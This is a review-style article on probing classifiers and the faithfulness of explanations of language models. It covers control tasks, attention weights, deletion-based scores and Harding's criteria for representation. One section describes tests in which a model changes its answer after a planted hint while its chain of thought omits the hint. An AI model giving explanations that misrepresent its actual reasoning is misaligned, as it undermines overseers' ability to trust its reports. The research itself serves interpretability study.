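# Probing classifiers and faithfulness: what diagnostic tests show about the information language models encode and use

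## What a probing classifier is and what it was thought to show

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small model that researchers train to predict a property of a text from the internal activations of another model, usually a language model. The property is most often linguistic, such as a word's part of speech, the tense of the main verb, or whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. If the probe predicts well on sentences it was not trained on, the activations must contain something correlated with the property. Researchers in natural language processing began using the method around 2015 and applied it to many models and properties. Since about 2018 they have disagreed about what a probe's success shows, particularly whether a model that contains information also uses it.

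### How a probe works

A language model turns each word of a text into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives, using weights set during training, and produces new lists for the next layer. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every word that might come next. The numbers a layer produces are called activations, and the full list for a word or sentence is called its representation at that layer. A representation usually has hundreds or thousands of entries, and a person can't tell what they mean by looking at them.

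Suppose the text so far is "The keys to the cabinet". The next word should be "are", because the subject is "keys", even though the nearest noun is singular. A researcher wants to know whether the representation of "cabinet" at, for example, the sixth layer encodes whether the subject is singular or plural. She collects thousands of sentence openings, each labeled by whether its subject is singular or plural, runs them through the language model, and saves the sixth-layer vector of each opening's last word. She then trains a classifier to predict the label from the vector. The simplest choice is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the vector by its own weight, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs "plural" if the total is above zero. Training adjusts only the probe's weights and constant, while the language model stays frozen. Finally, she measures the probe's accuracy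 on openings she held back from training.

The choice of sentences matters. The subject-number task in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) has 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences. Half the subjects are singular and half plural, so guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy. No subject noun in the test sentences occurs as a subject in training, so the probe cannot succeed by memorizing which nouns are plural.

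*Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov's 2022 critical review, provides notation that can describe most of the later literature. The original model f, trained on the original dataset D_O, maps an input x to an output ŷ. Here x is "The keys to the cabinet" and ŷ is the predicted next word. The output of layer l for that input is f_l(x). The probe g maps f_l(x) to ẑ, a guess at the property z, whose value here is "plural". The labelled examples for training and testing the probe form the probing dataset, D_P. The probe's score, PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P), depends on the probe, the model and both datasets, so if one probe has an accuracy of 90 per cent, a different probe or a different set of sentences may give another figure for the same f.

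### Why researchers looked inside

Before probing, researchers usually judged a representation by using it in a larger task, such as sentiment classification or question answering, and measuring how well the system did. These tests don't show how the system gets its answers. A model that continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" may have identified the subject, or it may follow a cruder rule, such as agreeing with the first noun. It is easy to write sentences that distinguish these two rules, but nobody has a full list of the rules a system could be following in a complex task. Conneau and colleagues recall that in one test of entailment, where a system must judge whether one sentence follows from another, checking for explicit negation words was enough to get good accuracy. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues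 (2016) described their work as a step towards "opening the black box" and complained that comparing representations by task performance is coarse and reveals little about the kind of information they hold.

Probing replaced a complex question with a simple one, and it needed only a vector from the model. Conneau and colleagues presented probing tasks as more general than earlier ways of looking inside sentence encoders, many of which worked for only one architecture. They called those earlier methods "model introspection techniques". By "introspection" they meant people inspecting the model, though the word has since also come to mean a model reporting on its own states.

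This motive still applies to newer models. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an "interpretability gap" between what models do and what people understand about how they do it. They credit the probing work of 2016 to 2019 with producing a rich catalogue of information present in activations, and add that researchers still need to consider what they can conclude from its presence.

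### From "captures" to "computes"

The earliest claims were modest. Köhn (2015), in *What's in an Embedding?*, trained linear classifiers on static word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed vector whatever its context. The classifiers predicted part of speech, number, tense, gender and case across seven languages, as far as the data allowed. Köhn compared them with a baseline that always picks the most common class, and concluded that embeddings "capture" syntactic and morphological information. He chose linear classifiers because they divide the space into convex regions, one for each class, so high accuracy means that plural nouns, for example, lie together in one region. This describes only how the vectors are arranged, because a table of word vectors has no behaviour of its own.

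Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016) applied the method to a working system, classifying the hidden states of a neural translation model by grammatical properties. As Belinkov quotes them, they wanted to know what kind of syntactic information "is learned, and how much". Adi and colleagues probed vectors for whole sentences, testing for sentence length, the presence of a given word and the order of two words. They stated the premise that if no classifier can be trained to predict a property from the vector, then the vector does not encode it, but immediately added "or rather, not encoded in a useful way".

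The word "probe" comes from work on images. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached a linear classifier to each layer of several image-recognition networks. They compared these probes to thermometers placed at many points, and kept them from influencing the network's training so that the measurement would not change what was being measured. In one network, ResNet-50, the probe's error in naming the object in a picture was 99 per cent on the raw pixels and fell almost steadily with depth, to 31 per cent at the last block they measured. They saw probes as a way to ask whether "any information about factor ___" is present in some part of a model.

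Conneau and colleagues used slightly different wording. They set ten probing tasks for sentence encoders, networks that compress a sentence into one vector, and explained success on the tense task by saying that the encoder "is storing readable tense information" in its vectors. "Readable" still describes what a classifier can do, but "storing" goes further by attributing an activity to the encoder.

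*Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, 2017) contains the boldest interpretation of probing results. Hupkes and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and update a vector at each step, to solve bracketed sums such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)). Such sums can be solved recursively, by working out each bracket separately and storing the partial results, or cumulatively, by keeping a single running total for the whole expression. After the symbol 3 in this sum, the recursive procedure gives −1, the value inside the current bracket, and the cumulative procedure gives 6. Hupkes and colleagues trained linear probes, which they called diagnostic classifiers, to predict each series of intermediate values from the network's vectors. On long expressions,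 the predicted values correlated with the cumulative series at 0.95 and with the recursive series at 0.52. They concluded that the network follows a strategy roughly like the cumulative one.

This is stronger evidence than a single accuracy figure because it compares two rival hypotheses. Hupkes and colleagues acknowledged that the cumulative probes did badly on right-branching expressions, where the hypothesis gave no reason to expect trouble. The general principle behind their conclusion is weaker. They start from the idea that if a network is computing some information, "or merely keeping track of it", a classifier should be able to extract that information. They then infer that when a classifier does extract it, the information is "indeed computed by the network". This is the converse of their starting idea and does not follow from it. A classifier might succeed because the information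 was already in the input and the network did not remove it.

Hupkes and colleagues preferred linear probes because the network's output layer also reads its vector linearly, so a linear probe has access to roughly the same information. They warned that a more complex probe might infer features that are "not actually used by the network". This warning leaves the mistaken impression that a linear probe would find only features the network does use. Belinkov later noted that probing papers often use terms such as quality, readability and usability without defining them precisely.

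### Encoded, decodable and used

Early terminology blurred the distinctions between encoded, decodable and used properties. A property is encoded when the representation contains some statistical information about it, whether or not any particular classifier can extract that information. It is decodable when a decoder from a stated family, such as linear classifiers, can predict it from the representation. The model uses the property when changing only that property in the representation would change what the model does.

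Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, define all three formally. Encoding requires that the mutual information between the representation and the property be greater than zero, meaning that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Decodability requires that some decoder in a chosen family have an expected error below a chosen tolerance, so a claim of decodability is incomplete unless it specifies both. Use requires that the distribution of the model's outputs change when an experimenter changes the property's value. Su and Zhang apply that intervention to the state of the world that the model observes. For language, the narrower intervention on the representation is more informative, because replacing "keys" with "key" in the text changes the word as well as the subject's number.

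Even the plain text "The keys to the cabinet" encodes the number of its subject, since any reader of English can work it out. A model's layers cannot add to this information. Alain and Bengio point to the data processing inequality, a theorem by which no step of computation can increase the information that its result carries about the original input. Yet their probes did better at deeper layers, because the layers rearrange information into a form that a linear classifier can read, while the total stays the same or shrinks. They compare a picture of a lion with a dump of the file's bytes, which contains more information than the picture but doesn't help a person see the danger and run.

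A property can be encoded without being linearly decodable. Suppose two activations are each independently +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the subject of a sentence is plural exactly when they match, so that together they determine whether it is singular or plural. A linear probe, which can only weight and add the activations, gets at most three of the four combinations right, so it fails if the researcher requires 90 per cent accuracy. A nonlinear probe that multiplies them gets all four right. The language model's later layers are also nonlinear and might well do the same multiplication, so a failed linear probe does not rule out that the model uses the property.

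A property can also be decodable even if the model doesn't use it. Su and Zhang prove this with a representation made of two independent parts, M and Z, and a model whose output depends only on the sign of Z. A decoder can recover M perfectly by copying it, yet changing M never affects the output. Similarly, suppose a language model stores the grammatical number of the subject in one activation and that of the nearest noun in another, and makes its verb agree with the nearest noun. A probe for subject number would score 100 per cent, but the model would write "The keys to the cabinet is". On sentences where the two nouns agree in number, the verb would be correct, so the probe and the model's behaviour together would seem to show, wrongly, that the model uses subject number to choose the verb.

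### What a high score leaves open

A probe's score may be due to the probe itself, because a classifier with enough adjustable weights can learn a task on its own or memorize its training examples. Alain and Bengio worried about this in 2016 because large networks had managed to fit entirely random labels on a standard image collection. Hewitt and Liang (2019) later used random labels to check probes, in a test called the control task.

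A probe's accuracy may be due to the input rather than to anything the model learned. Early papers reported evidence of this that deserved more attention than it got. Conneau and colleagues tested whether probes could tell if a sentence's subject was singular or plural. The probes were 90 to 91 per cent accurate with one type of encoder trained on translation, 85.8 per cent with the same type of encoder with random, untrained weights, and 82.1 per cent with a plain average of the word vectors. Training the encoder therefore accounted for only about five of the roughly forty points above chance. Much of the rest can be explained by the test sentences, since in about three quarters of them the subject's number is also the more common number in the sentence as a whole. Adi and colleagues found something similar for word order. Averaging word vectors destroys their order, yet a probe given an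 averaged sentence vector and the vectors of two words could tell which word came first 70 per cent of the time. Without the sentence vector, accuracy fell by only about three points, because the probe had mostly learned which words tend to precede which in English.

Even if both doubts about a probe's score are resolved, a third question remains. Belinkov asks, "Does model f use the information discovered by probe g?" and judges that early work largely took this for granted. Whether a probe's result can serve as a faithful explanation, one that accurately reflects how the model reached its output, depends on the answer. Probing alone cannot answer the question, because the probe only learns to predict z from the saved vectors f_l(x). The model's own output, the choice between "are" and "is", plays no part in the probe's training or score.

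## What makes an explanation of a language model faithful

An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) started from this informal definition, which later work often repeats, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Papers had claimed or denied for years that explanations were faithful, but Jacovi and Goldberg found no consistent formal definition in natural language processing (NLP). They therefore collected the tests that researchers were using and identified what each one assumed.

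### Faithful and plausible

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, or the reverse. For example, developers might add a component that writes a justification for each of a classifier's decisions, and train it on justifications written by people. The component learns to write plausible justifications, but nothing ensures that they describe how the classifier reached its decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasons that had nothing to do with the prediction.

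People's ratings of explanations measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation's accuracy wouldn't need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out comparing explanations with correct answers supplied by people. Those answers reflect what the model should have done, but a faithful explanation of a mistake has to describe the mistake.

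They also reject usefulness as a measure of faithfulness, and illustrate why with a hypothetical system. It highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights, so they make better decisions, even though the highlights don't show what the model relied on.

### Three assumptions behind the tests

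Nobody can observe a model's true reasoning process directly, so a test of faithfulness has to compare the explanation with something else. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the existing tests to three assumptions.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that always make the same predictions. The assumption also supports a measure called fidelity, which is how often an explanation's predictions match the model's. Fidelity can be measured when the explanation can make predictions itself, as a short list of rules can.

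This assumption is doubtful as a general rule. The recursive and cumulative procedures that Hupkes and colleagues compared both solve every bracketed sum correctly, but they use different intermediate steps. Under the assumption, an explanation method that correctly distinguished a network using one procedure from a network using the other would count as unfaithful.

The prediction assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Researchers apply it by changing an input slightly, checking that the output stays the same, and seeing whether the explanation does too. If the explanation changes, they attribute the change to the explanation method, though the model may have reached the same output through different reasoning.

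The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. It underlies heat maps, which colour each word by its supposed importance. Jacovi and Goldberg report this assumption without endorsing it.

All three are better at refuting faithfulness than at establishing it, because one counterexample refutes a method, while a proof might require checking every possible input. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail such a test eventually. An explanation is simpler than the model it explains, so it loses information and must misrepresent the model's reasoning on some inputs. They therefore propose asking how faithful a method is, and on which tasks and inputs. A method might be faithful enough for judging the sentiment of film reviews but not for answering questions, or for one region of inputs but not another. They left others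 to work out how to measure these degrees.

### The attention dispute

The best-known argument over faithfulness in NLP was about attention weights. In the models being debated, a recurrent network called an LSTM reads a text in both directions and produces a vector for each word. An attention layer then assigns the vectors weights that add up to 1, and the model classifies the text from the weighted average. Many papers displayed the weights as a heat map and treated the heavily weighted words as the reasons for the decision.

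*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested two things that should be true if attention weights are faithful explanations. The first is that the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance. The paper used the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in the word's input, and leave-one-out, which measures how much the output changes when the word is deleted. It compared how each measure ranked the words using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. On film reviews, attention had a τ of about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with leave-one-out. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, neither figure exceeded 0.14.

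When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, the agreement with gradients rose to about 0.65 on both datasets. This suggests that agreement was lower with the LSTM because its vector for "waste" also contains information from the surrounding words. A large weight on that vector is therefore not necessarily a large weight on the word.

Jain and Wallace also expected that different attention weights would lead to different predictions. Keeping the rest of the model fixed, they shuffled each text's weights 100 times. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the output almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste". The search found a set that emphasised "was" instead, and the model's output was still 0.01, which is firmly negative. Shuffling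 the weights typically changed the output by only 0.006. Jain and Wallace reasoned that "waste" and "was" could not both be responsible for the prediction. There were exceptions. When a model identified diabetes from a patient's hospital discharge summary, a few words seemed decisive, and moving weight away from them did change the prediction.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that this search was too unconstrained. An attention layer computes its weights using parameters trained with the rest of the model, but Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text without using those parameters. They therefore had not shown that any trained model would produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that "existence does not entail exclusivity", meaning that a prediction can have a second explanation without the first being false.

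They ran four experiments of their own:

- They trained models whose attention weights always stayed equal. On one news dataset this lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, only from 0.964 to 0.960, and on the diabetes task from 0.775 to 0.706. A task that doesn't need attention can't settle the dispute, so they set the two news datasets aside.
- They trained eight models from different random starting points to see how much attention varies anyway. It varied little on short sentences about films. For patients without diabetes it varied a lot, which makes the divergent weights found by Jain and Wallace less remarkable there.
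- They gave the LSTM's weights to a simple network that looks at each word in isolation. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with these weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, and 0.863 with equal weights.
- They trained an adversary, a complete second model rewarded for matching the first model's outputs and penalised for attending to the same words.

The adversary met the standard that Wiegreffe and Pinter had set for Jain and Wallace, and partly succeeded. On film reviews, it kept an F1 score of 0.906 and its outputs differed from the original model's by 0.014 on average, while its attention diverged from the original by 0.405, out of a maximum of about 0.69. Under the model assumption, this counts against attention as a faithful explanation. However, the simple network performed poorly with attention weights from a more extreme adversary, scoring only 0.700.

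Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that their adversarial models should concern anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation". Their experiment with the simple network has the same limit as a probe. It shows that the attention weights contain useful information about which words matter for the task, because another network can benefit from it, but it doesn't show what the LSTM did with that information.

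### Scoring explanations by deleting words

Jain and Wallace also took part in an attempt to put faithfulness on a scale. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. They call such a passage a rationale, and proposed two scores for a rationale r that an explanation method picks out of a text x. Let m(x)_j be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class j. Then

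comprehensiveness = m(x)_j − m(x \ r)_j

sufficiency = m(x)_j − m(r)_j

where x \ r is the text without the rationale. If the rationale contains everything the model relied on, removing it should sharply reduce the model's confidence, so high comprehensiveness is good. If the rationale is enough by itself, keeping only those words should change little, so a good sufficiency score is low.

Suppose a model gives "a brilliant and moving film" a 0.95 probability of being positive, and the rationale is "brilliant" and "moving". If the model gives the remaining words, "a and film", a probability of 0.55, comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.55 = 0.40. If it gives "brilliant moving" 0.93, sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02. Both are good scores. But if the rationale is "brilliant" alone, and the model gives "a and moving film" 0.94, comprehensiveness falls to 0.01. The model may well have used "brilliant",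 but "moving" is enough to keep its confidence high. Comprehensiveness relies on the linearity assumption, which is that words contribute independently.

Some methods score every word instead of marking out a passage. For these, DeYoung and colleagues delete the highest-scoring 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words and average the results. On film reviews, attention weights had a comprehensiveness of 0.129, against 0.058 for random scores. LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text, reached 0.187. Attention agreed better than LIME with the passages that people had marked, so it was more plausible but less faithful by this measure.

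The comparison may be unfair to attention, because LIME typically alters texts by removing words and the score tests explanations the same way. *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (Manna and Sett, 2024) repeats a wider objection that such scores mainly measure how closely an explanation method resembles the test.

Deleting words also creates texts unlike any the model met in training, such as "a and film", so a drop in confidence could reflect the loss of important words or just the strangeness of what remains. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that, for a given trained model, the deletion undoubtedly caused the drop, but the size of the drop depends on things that people don't expect an explanation to reflect. For example, a model trained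 to classify single words as positive or negative might be tested by replacing the word with a blank marker. Because the model never saw the marker in training, its output for it depends largely on its random starting weights and its designers' settings. Every importance score in the test is a comparison with that arbitrary output.

Their remedy is to include texts with randomly removed words in the training data. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average but made models up to 22.9 points more accurate on such texts. They picked rationales by trying random sets of words and keeping the best. With the new training, the comprehensiveness of these rationales fell from 55.8 to 31.6 points for yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. Much of the original score therefore seems to have come from the models' erratic behaviour on strange inputs. The remedy produces a different model, though,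 so it does little to help someone explain a model already in use.

Manna and Sett search for a small change to the text, such as a synonym or a misspelling rather than a deletion, that flips the model's prediction. They keep the altered text only if the model is at least 70 per cent confident in its new prediction. They assume that different predictions come from different reasoning, so a faithful method should give the two texts different explanations. They describe this as a necessary but not sufficient condition for faithfulness. It is a weak condition, because a method that assigned importance at random would also give different explanations.

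### Explanations that models write

Language models can also explain their answers in words, either afterwards or in a chain of thought, where the model writes out reasoning before it answers. Researchers usually test these explanations by editing the input. For example, a researcher asks a model whether 3! equals 3 or 6, and the model chooses 6. The researcher then asks again, adding a suggestion that the answer is 3. If the model switches to 3 and its reasoning doesn't mention the suggestion, the reasoning counts as unfaithful. Other tests insert a mistake into the chain of thought and check whether the final answer changes, or insert words into the question and check whether the explanation mentions them.

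Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that all of these tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they compare one output with another. A faithful explanation has to match the process that produced the answer, which the tests do not examine. A model could produce answers by one internal pathway and explanations by another, with the two trained to agree. Parcalabescu and Frank regard self-consistency as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. Even a failed test can be hard to interpret because, as they point out, we shouldn't expect an explanation to mention the suggestion if the model did not recognise it as an influence.

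"On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations" was the first paper to compare the existing tests on a common set of 11 open models and five tasks, and the tests gave widely different results. The paper also introduces a measure called CC-SHAP, which estimates how much each input word contributes to the model's answer and to its explanation, then compares the two patterns. This is a step closer to the model's processing, but the paper still calls it a measure of self-consistency. According to the paper, judging faithfulness would require looking inside the model, and even then it is unclear how far the processing behind the answer and the processing behind the explanation could differ before the explanation stopped being faithful.

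### Testing the tests

When two tests disagree, researchers need a way to decide which is right. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) includes FaithMATE, a framework for examining the reliability of existing faithfulness metrics for chains of thought. Sun also distinguishes utility, whether an explanation helps people reach their goals, from both plausibility and faithfulness.

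Another approach is to build data for which the right answer is known. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) does this for explanations of how much a concept, such as a job applicant's education, affects a model's output. It starts with a structural causal model, a set of equations that determine each concept from its causes and random noise. In the dataset of job applications, for example, gender influences an applicant's rated quality only through other concepts, such as education and work experience. GPT-4o then turns the concepts into a personal statement, following a template and a short profile of the writer.

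To find the effect of a concept, Toker and colleagues change its value and keep the noise, template and profile fixed. They recompute every concept that depends on it and have GPT-4o write the statement again, using settings that remove randomness from its word choice. The new text is a structural counterfactual, which is the statement as it would have been if that one concept had been different. The reference effect is the difference between the explained model's outputs on the original and new texts, and a faithful explanation should match it.

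Explanations can be scored in two ways. Error distance measures how far the estimated effect is from the reference effect, with 0 as a perfect score. Order-faithfulness is the proportion of comparisons in which the explanation ranks two changes correctly. If changing work experience affects an output more than changing education does, the explanation should rank work experience higher, whatever scale it uses. Random rankings would be right about half the time.

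Toker and colleagues tested eight methods on five models and three datasets, including one on disease detection and one on violence against nurses. The best method for explaining individual predictions finds a similar real example in which the concept differs and compares the model's outputs on the two. It had an error distance of 0.34 and an order-faithfulness of 0.74. A method that asks a language model to edit the text had an error distance of 0.55 and an order-faithfulness of 0.49, which is no better than chance. LEACE, which erases a concept from the model's representations, scored 0.65 and 0.46 on the same measures, though they could apply it only to disease detection and to open models.

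The top methods ranked in the opposite order on an earlier benchmark, CEBaB, where edits by language models beat matching. People had written CEBaB's counterfactuals by editing short restaurant reviews. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating how people edit a text, which helps only when human edits are the reference. So even a benchmark with explicit counterfactuals can favour methods that resemble the way those counterfactuals were made.

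They call their counterfactuals "silver" because the texts and the causal equations are artificial. The reference effect is also of limited use for research on probes, because it only connects a change in the text to a change in the output. It can validate a claim that education affects a model's verdict on an applicant, but not a claim about which layer encodes education or whether later layers use that encoding.

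### What would make a probe faithful

Unlike the methods considered so far, a probe does not try to explain a decision. A result such as "the sixth-layer representation of 'cabinet' encodes a plural subject" does not by itself explain why the model wrote "are".

To turn the probe's result into an explanation of the model's decision, a researcher has to add the claim that later layers get the subject's number from the representation of "cabinet" and use it to choose the verb. If the model instead gets the number from its representation of "keys", the explanation is unfaithful even if the probe on "cabinet" is perfectly accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, and the added claim can hold in part, for example in sentences with one intervening noun but not in longer ones.

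Some of the tests described above work poorly for probes. Two models might produce identical outputs while storing grammatical number at different layers. Accurate probes would then give different results for the two models, and under the model assumption they would wrongly count as unfaithful. Deletion tests have a closer counterpart in probing, where a researcher can remove a property from a representation instead of a word from a text. Hase and colleagues' objection applies here too, because the altered representation may be unlike any the model normally produces.

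Probes also conflict with the rule against using correct answers to judge faithfulness, since researchers train and score them on the true labels. Suppose a model writes "The key to the cabinets are" because it has wrongly treated the subject as plural. The true label is "singular", so researchers would mark a probe that outputs "plural" as wrong and one that outputs "singular" as right, even though the first probe has read the model correctly.

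### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, builds such mistakes into an account of what it means for a model to represent something. Machine-learning researchers call any internal vector a representation. Philosophers of cognitive science use the word more strictly, for an internal state that is about something and helps explain what a system does. Harding proposes three criteria for when a set of activations represents a property in this stricter sense:

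- **Information.** The activations carry information about the property.
- **Use.** The system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation.** The activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong for a particular input.

A successful probe is enough to satisfy the information criterion. Harding reasons that a probe's expected loss, measured in bits, can't be lower than the uncertainty that remains about the property once the activations are known. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, there is one bit of uncertainty about number before the activations are known. A probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits therefore shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about number.

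Showing that a model uses information about a property requires an intervention. Nobody knows how the later layers decode this information, so Harding treats probes as stand-ins for the ways they might do it. The researcher alters the activations so that the predictions of every accurate and plausible probe for the property become less certain, while probes for all other properties give nearly the same results as before. If the model's output then gets worse in the expected way, the model was using the information.

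The words "in the expected way" rule out some misleading results. After "the man with the children", a model might give "is" a 99 per cent probability and "are" 1 per cent. If removing number information changes this to 50 per cent each, the model was probably using number. If the model instead favours "was" over "were" by 99 to 1, its choice of tense has changed, but it still treats the subject as singular. The intervention must also preserve other properties, because an attempt to remove number might scramble the model's analysis of which words belong together. This could lead it to choose the wrong verb even if it never used number.

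To test for misrepresentation, the researcher corrects the activations instead of erasing information from them. Harding imagines a model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher who suspects that the model has taken "waltzes" for a verb. If changing the activations so that probes identify the word as a noun makes the model more likely to accept the sentence, the result supports the suspicion. This test gives meaning to the idea that a model misrepresents a property. A probe's error rate alone does not, since a probe may err because the activations are misleading or because the probe is poor.

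Philosophers disagree about the third criterion, misrepresentation. Harding includes it because representations should help explain a system's failures as well as its successes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects it, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves, and also objects to tying a general account of representation to a particular task. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) asks when a model has something like beliefs. It has counterparts to the information and use criteria but treats misrepresentation as redundant for its purposes.

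*Use and usability* (2026), which compares ideas of representation across neuroscience, philosophy and computer science, also supports the criterion of use, with a similar point about brains. If one area holds information in a decodable form but doesn't pass it on to other areas, the information has no role in producing behaviour and may not count as a representation.

No experiment can fully meet Harding's conditions, because they refer to every plausible probe and every other property. Harding treats them as an ideal that experiments approach to different degrees. In practice, a researcher can train several probes for the target property, choose a limited set of other properties to monitor, and compare the intervention with random changes of the same size. If a random change disturbs the monitored properties just as much, she can learn little about the intervention from the damage to them.

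## Control experiments on the probe: random labels, random networks and simple baselines

A successful probe meets Harding's information criterion, but it may have scored well by memorising its training examples or using information in the input text, rather than anything the language model learned. Researchers check for this by repeating the experiment with random labels, with an untrained language model, or without a language model.

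### Random labels

A part-of-speech probe might score well because nouns and verbs have different representations. It might also score well by recognising each word and recalling the tag that went with it in training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised the control task to estimate how far recall alone can take a probe. For part of speech, the steps are:

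1. Draw a random tag for each distinct word in the corpus from the 45 tags in use, with common tags more likely. If "cabinet" draws "past-tense verb", that becomes its label everywhere.
2. Relabel the training and test sentences with these tags.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the same representations to predict the new labels.
4. Subtract this probe's accuracy from that of the probe trained on the real labels. The difference is the probe selectivity.

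The random tags follow no grammatical rule, so the probe has to learn them word by word and can only guess the tags of test words that were absent from training. Each word has to keep the same tag throughout, because if every occurrence had its own random tag, no probe could predict the tags in new sentences better than chance.

Hewitt and Liang built another control for dependency edges, where the probe must find the word that a given word grammatically depends on. In "The dog barked", for example, "dog" depends on "barked". In the control, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules, so that the correct answer for that word is always the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last word of the sentence.

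They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers of LSTMs that read text in both directions. Some probes were linear, or bilinear for dependency edges, which involve pairs of words. Others were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small neural networks that can also learn nonlinear patterns. These are the accuracies, in per cent, for probes with the default settings:

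| Task | Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Probe selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The MLP beat the linear probe by only a tenth of a point on real parts of speech but was far better at learning meaningless tags. Its small advantage on the real tags is therefore poor evidence that ELMo encodes part of speech nonlinearly. For dependency edges, the MLP did slightly better with the random rules than with the real grammar.

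Much of the low selectivity came from oversized probes. Reducing the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity on part of speech from 4.5 to 16.6 while lowering accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular way to regularise a probe, switches off random units during training, and it lowered selectivity slightly, from 4.5 to 4.1. But the simplest probe is not always best. Even after Hewitt and Liang had tuned the probes for selectivity, an MLP with two hidden layers found 92.8 per cent of dependency edges and the bilinear probe 91.0 per cent, which suggests that a bilinear function cannot extract some of the syntactic information.

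The linear and MLP probes also made different errors. The MLP often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, a mistake the linear probe made less often. The correct tag was singular, because the word is part of a company's name. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP detected the plural ending and the proper noun separately and combined them. If so, the MLP was constructing a category that ELMo had not represented in that form.

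### What the subtraction measures

Several studies had found that ELMo's first layer was better than its second for predicting part of speech. Hewitt and Liang's linear probes also had higher accuracy on the first layer (97.2 per cent, against 96.6 on the second), but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). They attribute this to the first layer being closer to the input, which makes individual words easier for a probe to identify.

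The reversal comes entirely from the control task, where accuracy on the random labels was 71.2 per cent for the first layer and about 65.2 per cent for the second. This is evidence that word identity helped the probe less at the second layer. It doesn't show that the second layer contains more information about part of speech, and Hewitt and Liang leave open which layer represents it better. The ranking also didn't reverse for every probe. For dependency edges, the bilinear probe's selectivity was higher on the first layer (6.7) than on the second (6.2).

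*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for baselines but objects to control tasks. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag. The ideal solution is to memorise each word's tag and guess the most common tag for unfamiliar words, so the task is rather trivial and doesn't resemble natural language. The paper instead proposes control functions, which are part of the information-theoretic approach.

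*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity was misleading. Its probe, which turns the probing task into a prompt for the language model, reached 74.48 per cent accuracy on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones. It therefore appeared to be the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that a representation cannot encode random labels. This assumption is doubtful because each random tag is a fixed function of the word, so any representation that identifies the word also encodes its tag in the statistical sense.

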